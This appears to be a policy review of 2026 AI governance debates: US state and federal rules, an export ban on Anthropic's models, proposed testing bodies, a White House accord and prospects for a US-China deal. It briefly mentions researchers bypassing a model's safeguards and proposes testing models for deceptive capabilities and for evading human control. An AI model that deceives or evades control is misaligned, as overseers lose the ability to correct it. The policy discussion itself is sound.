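US states have begun to write binding AI rules. Duffy's January 2026 forecast listed an Illinois requirement that employers disclose AI-driven decisions, a broad Colorado law and a California law on labeling AI content. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. In March 2026, the White House published a national framework asking Congress to override many of those laws. The framework's recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them, so state officials still have choices to make. More than 470 participants signed up for Elbaum's November briefing for state and local officials, *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy*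 (2026), on the technology and the geopolitical forces affecting AI policy.

In an order on June 2, 2026, Trump moved back toward federal oversight by asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for a cybersecurity review, up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Ferren and Nguyen write in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version with a ninety-day review over worries about competition with China. Nguyen thought the hardest task would be defining which models the order covers, because a narrow definition would miss dangerous systems and a broad one would overwhelm the few people able to test them. Ferren expected American companies to cooperate, if only to avoid stricter rules. But he doubted that the review would gain much time, because other developers might soon reproduce the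 same hacking abilities in models that anyone can download.

### The export ban on Anthropic's models

Within two weeks the government used a much stronger power. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, by CFR's president, Michael Froman, describes how it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, some of whom had helped create the models. US citizens could in theory keep using Claude Fable 5, the consumer version, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell citizens and foreigners apart across such a widely used product, so the directive amounted to a ban for everyone.

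People disagreed about the cause. Some blamed Anthropic for sharing powerful versions with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and still others said outside researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Froman thought the precedent mattered more than the exact cause. He believed the episode settled that government, not companies, would decide when a model was too dangerous. But without a proper statute, officials had to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions," and companies could not predict what officials would do next.

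Froman argued that the ban left other countries with a harder choice between building on American models that Washington might cut off at any time and using domestic or open-source alternatives. Most of the open-source models came from China, and he considered them less capable and risky in other ways. Some governments might accept weaker technology in return for control over it, which would undermine the American goal of tying allies to US systems.

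The EU influences foreign developers by controlling access to its customers. The US government instead used its control over a supplier to cut off foreign customers, which works faster but gives those customers a reason to look for another supplier. Froman expected Fable 5 to return, and Anthropic made a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available in November. Even a short interruption, however, can affect which system a foreign hospital or ministry chooses when it plans to use that system for years.

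### A standards body that allies could trust

A permanent regulator could replace this improvisation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and which regulates brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Under his proposal, frontier developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required to release a model in the United States.

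Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought this model could work but identified five unresolved questions:

1. How can the body be independent if the companies it judges pay for it? Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis.
2. How should it handle national security? Its findings could be useful to spies, and its access to every leading laboratory would make it a target.
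3. Why would the public or allied governments consider it legitimate?
4. Who guarantees its access to models, and where will it find qualified testers? Companies currently decide what outsiders may examine, and they employ much of the available talent.
5. What can its tests establish? Researchers have no settled science of frontier assessment, and a model can change after it passes.

The article's main proposal is to divide the work so that AI companies can pay for testing without influencing the standards or the results. People funded from outside the industry would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested." AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organization, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing a group like RAND, which can do classified research, with one like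 the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

The authors would also tie companies' funding to multiyear access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that neither could end unnoticed. They would have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of approving a single version of a model at one point in time.

They argue that allies need seats on the certifying body because an American certificate has value abroad only if other governments trust it. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to accept the judgment of a body that American companies fund and only Americans direct. If allied governments help run it, they can question its methods before it judges a model. American developers would benefit too, since a trusted certificate could help them compete with cheaper foreign systems.

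This is a better basis for international acceptance than purely American approval, but the plan leaves difficult details open. It does not specify whether allied representatives would vote or which classified findings they could see. An ally that cannot examine the evidence for an important decision may trust the body no more than if it had no seat. The plan also does not identify who would provide the non-industry money that the specifications' independence depends on.

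### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The document describes internal controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding."

Connor Martin, a CFR fellow outside the program, criticized the accord two days later in CFR's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He had previously negotiated agreements for the government committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord instead says that its signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the safeguards, so nobody can prove that a company has breached it. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Martin thought this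 could signal that the government would not use antitrust law against companies cooperating on safety.

He likened the accord to the more detailed voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded."

Martin's deeper objection is that a company will move staff and computing power toward safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on capability. He cited Anthropic's $8 billion operating loss in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion, as a sign of the commercial pressure. If he is right, even a binding law may do too little. The EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3 percent of turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $138 million, or less than 2 percent of its loss. The Commission's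 power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

"Toothless" accurately describes the text, but the signers also knew that Washington had forced one of them to withdraw a model in June and could do so again. That threat might encourage cooperation, though it gives companies no clear standard to meet and foreign governments no say in how Washington uses it.

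In early October the White House created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen expected the task force to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization and then assess whether the government needed further powers. Duffy discussed the task force's dealings with AI companies at a CFR meeting on November 16, *AI Safety and Governance* (2026). She appeared with Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology.

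Nguyen's October proposals give outsiders less power than the July plan he wrote with Tabassi and Duffy. The six companies would be the core members, and public interest groups would advise on standards and could take complaints to a government overseer. The July plan reserved seats for allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, while the October proposals offer them a forum to participate and give feedback. The companies and the White House may accept this more readily. But allied governments would be commenting on standards that American companies write, which is close to the arrangement that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected them to reject.

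## Which international rules the fellows think are feasible

CFR's fellows have made forecasts about most kinds of international AI rules, from treaties to technical standards. They are more optimistic about rules that require governments to give up less.

### Binding agreements and technical standards

In the January 2026 collection by McGuire and colleagues, Michael Horowitz wrote that large-scale binding agreements on AI were unlikely that year, given "the Trump administration's approach to the world." He expected practical work to continue in standards bodies, where engineers, companies and officials agree on technical specifications. Such a body might define how to test an image-recognition system for errors without needing a legislature to ratify the result. Companies often follow standards because customers expect it, and governments can later write them into law.

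Horowitz warned that China already uses these bodies to promote its vision of AI and help its companies succeed abroad. American companies and officials would have to decide whether to take part and counter that effort.

Brandt questioned whether Washington was ready to do so. Trump's AI Action Plan called for "vigorous" advocacy in diplomatic and standards bodies, but she asked whether the State and Commerce Departments would get the resources for it, and whether the United States could win allies' cooperation while criticizing how they govern AI. The State Department's 2025 dismissals of technology experts were a poor start. Brandt also argued that the two countries are in several AI races at once rather than a single one, competing over model development, military adoption and international norms, and that no single moment will decide the outcome. If she is right, a country that neglects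 standards work for a few years could lose influence even if it has the leading models.

Trump's later statements support Horowitz's reasoning. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A later president could take a different view, so the forecast applies to the Trump administration, not to treaties in general.

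### Why McGuire thinks a deal with China is unlikely

In January, McGuire thought a global nonproliferation framework for certain extremely advanced AI capabilities would be "a complicated task, but not impossible," because the United States dominates the world's AI infrastructure. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on September 24, he called a US-China agreement governing AI development "exceedingly unlikely under current strategic conditions."

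These judgments are compatible because the two kinds of agreement depend on China to different degrees. A nonproliferation framework would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and Washington could enforce much of it by refusing chips and cloud computing to anyone who broke the rules. A deal on development would require China to limit its own AI development. However, the January framework would still need Beijing's help, because control over American data centers would not stop anyone from downloading a capable Chinese model.

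McGuire argued in September that the American and Chinese governments both regard leadership in AI as vital to national security and put reducing the risks second. He estimates that American labs are six months to a year ahead, close enough for China to believe it can overtake them. He concludes that China will refuse any limits that would keep it behind, and the United States any that would end its lead.

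McGuire supports this with the history of nuclear arms control. Agreements in 1979, 1991 and 2010 set identical limits on American and Soviet or Russian delivery vehicles when the two sides were roughly equal. But under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. McGuire explains that Mikhail Gorbachev had by then concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race. He finds no case in which a country accepted limits on a strategically critical technology while it still thought it could catch up.

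The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water fits this pattern less well. McGuire notes that it bound both sides equally after each had tested extensively. But the Soviet Union signed even though the United States had several times as many warheads. Both could continue testing underground, so neither had to stop developing weapons. Unequal rivals may therefore accept a limit that leaves them another way to compete. An AI equivalent might be a ban on releasing models that could help terrorists build biological weapons, a danger that McGuire says both countries want to prevent. Each government could still develop such models in secret.

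### Verification and leverage

Before the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nobody could verify a deal limiting China's AI and that China would probably not abide by one. Arms control treaties before 1987 relied almost entirely on each side's own intelligence, while the missile treaty signed that year relied on intrusive inspections. An article in War on the Rocks shows why inspections are awkward for AI, using an imagined agreement in which both countries declare large training runs in advance. Checking the declarations thoroughly could expose strategically valuable information, but limited checks would leave each side unsure whether the other was cheating.

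McGuire also cites the only official US-China dialogue on AI safety under President Biden, held in 2024. He writes that the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. McGuire was a Biden official at the time, so his account comes from the US side. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also say the 2024 meeting stalled, and they recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts.

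McGuire wants Washington to improve the odds of a deal by convincing Beijing that it cannot catch up. His May article called for "maximum pressure" through export controls. Chinese companies can still buy some American AI chips, rent them through cloud services, smuggle them through other countries or make chips with American tools. He estimated that closing these loopholes could extend the US lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have more reason to accept limits that also applied to the United States. It would also have more reason to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

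He would combine this pressure with a dialogue that covers only safety, not export controls. He rejected loosening the controls because that would mean trusting China's goodwill. He also rejected waiting for an AI crisis comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though Washington and Moscow signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements within nine months of that crisis.

His plan would give China a reason to negotiate, but if the United States had a two-year lead, it might see little need to negotiate or restrain its own labs. The plan would also take time. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months, so they would double six times if the pressure took two years to work.

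American policy has not consistently followed his advice. In January he noted that the administration had recently loosened restrictions on powerful chips for China. By November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new US curbs on AI chips. The dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

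### What Trump and Xi agreed, and Carnegie's alternative

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

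In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classed these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They include no enforcement or verification and do not limit either country's AI. The Chinese government's account of the meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control," which echoed a 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

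McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is consistent with McGuire's view because a military can keep a human involved without giving up any weapon or using less AI.

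These results are close to what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another US think tank, proposed in July. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) agreed with McGuire that binding limits were probably out of reach and that export controls did not belong in the talks. He proposed "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would exchange tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. To avoid helping a rival compete, they would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. His example is a change that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

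Sheehan and McGuire disagree mainly about China's motives. McGuire thinks Beijing will negotiate seriously only after it loses hope of overtaking the United States. Sheehan thinks Beijing may already have reasons to make AI safer, and he points out that Chinese regulators have written the world's most detailed AI rules, which require models to be registered and tested. But those rules began as controls on online information, so although they show that Beijing can regulate AI companies, they don't show that it shares American fears of catastrophe.

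Sheehan's approach is still more feasible for now. A laboratory can use a good safety test even if it distrusts the test's designers. MacCarthy and Schonander also favor a modest technical exchange. But neither country could rely on the other to hold back a dangerous model, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

### Duffy's case for measures short of treaties

Duffy has argued for ways to influence AI governance that do not require rivals to agree. In her 2024 interview on The President's Inbox, she said governance should create incentives as well as constraints. About 30 percent of the world still had no internet connection, and China had outdone the United States in connecting Africa by offering affordable Huawei equipment. She wanted Washington to ask lower-income countries what they needed, help them expand connectivity and technical capacity, and give their engineers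 and scientists better access to standards bodies.

Access to standards bodies matters because countries outside them must use tests that others design. If a cancer-detection system misses tumors in one country's patients, for instance, an engineer from that country could push for a standard that requires developers to test on similar patients. Duffy said a UN treaty or the Hiroshima process "will also be important."

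Her proposals are easier to carry out than a treaty because they need only money and willing partners. The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue showed that governments also want this kind of help. But a better-connected country has no more power to stop a foreign company from releasing a dangerous model, and the money would have to come from the departments whose resources Brandt was worried about.

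By September 2026, Duffy was emphasizing problems at home. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) records a panel at Johns Hopkins University where Hendrix asked the speakers what they would tell Congress to do, leaving China aside. Duffy answered that the United States should build on its strengths, including openness, due process, accountability and its ability to attract talent. She complained that Americans did not know who was financing AI and many innovators did not know who was funding their own work. She also cited a data center in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby after officials cut short the permitting process that should have protected them.

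Congress could require financial disclosure without any other country's consent. Foreign governments would benefit too, because they could see who finances the American systems they buy.

### Segal on companies that know more than governments

Segal's 2026 essay *The AI Balance of Power* raises a problem for any agreement made only between states. He argues that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch governments unprepared. The companies also have far more money. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

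Companies could use this position to set technical and safety standards before governments do, which would constrain later regulation at home and abroad. If the labs agreed on how to measure whether a model is dangerous and built their testing around that method, governments negotiating a treaty two years later would probably adopt it, because they would have no alternative and lack the staff to develop one. Segal adds that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

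Governments therefore need the companies' knowledge to write a workable agreement and check compliance, but they can make it binding without the companies' consent. By barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June, Washington showed that a government can overrule a leading lab within days, though it is harder for officials to know when they should. An agreement between states could deal with this by requiring each government to obtain test results and model access from its own developers, instead of relying on what the companies choose to share.

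This would probably be easier for China. Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly commands the country's technology companies, even where their interests differ. The United States has no comparable arrangement, and he cites how the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company. He recommends close relations with the companies and regulation that supports innovation, and he warns that politicizing the relationship would make other countries distrust American technology. Following that advice could leave regulators dependent on the companies they oversee.

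### The survey of foreign policy experts

How many governments an agreement must include depends on how many countries can build frontier AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy specialists what they expected by 2035. They emailed CFR's individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, a CFR network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Of the respondents, 237 answered every section and 119 answered only the first two.

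Respondents used sliders running from zero to one hundred to answer two main questions. One was whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build frontier AI. The other was whether all major countries would follow common, enforceable rules or each would have its own competing framework. The combinations produce four possible worlds, which CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire, names as follows:

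| Who can build frontier AI | Common rules | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three actors | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Dozens of actors | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Most respondents expected competing rules. More than 80 percent rated the coherence of governance below fifty, and 52 percent rated it below thirty. They split over who would build frontier AI, with 46 percent expecting it to stay with a few actors and 54 percent expecting it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score between forty and sixty. Brandt and Segal think the division may reflect a disagreement about scaling, the idea that larger models with more data and computing power will keep improving predictably. If models do keep improving this way, frontier AI will stay expensive and few actors will be able to build it.

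Older respondents were less likely to expect AI to stay concentrated. Only 32 percent of those aged sixty-five and older expected this, compared with 53 percent of those aged fifty to sixty-four and 61 percent of those aged thirty-five to forty-nine. In the two younger groups combined, about 57 percent expected concentration. The overall majority for diffusion therefore depends on the large number of respondents aged sixty-five and older.

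There was more agreement on several other questions:

- The most common answer to who would drive a binding multilateral framework was a US-China agreement, ahead of the EU or the UN. In their July 30 article on the results, Brandt and Segal called this "a dim prospect" that would leave most of the world on the sidelines.
- More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. About 53 percent thought a US-China conflict would fragment it.
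- Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought frontier labs would gain the most.
- Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI.
- About 68 percent expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors.

Respondents rated how much each of seven events would matter if it happened, so the July article overstates the finding about accidents when it reports that respondents considered one the most likely trigger for change. More than 70 percent also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but that is true almost by definition. It is more revealing that 43 percent thought a treaty would concentrate AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear agreements, which limited how many countries could have the weapons.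 Countries without frontier AI might reject a treaty because it could concentrate AI in this way.

The respondents were mostly American in outlook and older than the general population. Among those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America, 41 percent were at least sixty-five, and 68 percent were men. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1 percent, or at most two people, so the answers about the Global South came almost entirely from people based elsewhere. While 73 percent of respondents rated themselves familiar or very familiar with international relations, only 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI. Brandt and Segal say they sought expert expectations, not a representative sample.

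The survey closed before the UN's Geneva Dialogue and the September meeting between Trump and Xi. It is good evidence that CFR's circle had little confidence in global AI rules by mid-2026. That pessimism could make rules less feasible, because officials have little reason to spend years on negotiations that their advisers expect to fail. But the survey doesn't show whether governments are unable to agree on rules or unwilling to try. Full coherence on its scale meant enforceable common rules for every major country, so a world with a working US-China incident channel, shared safety tests and a ban on releasing a few dangerous capabilities could still score below fifty.
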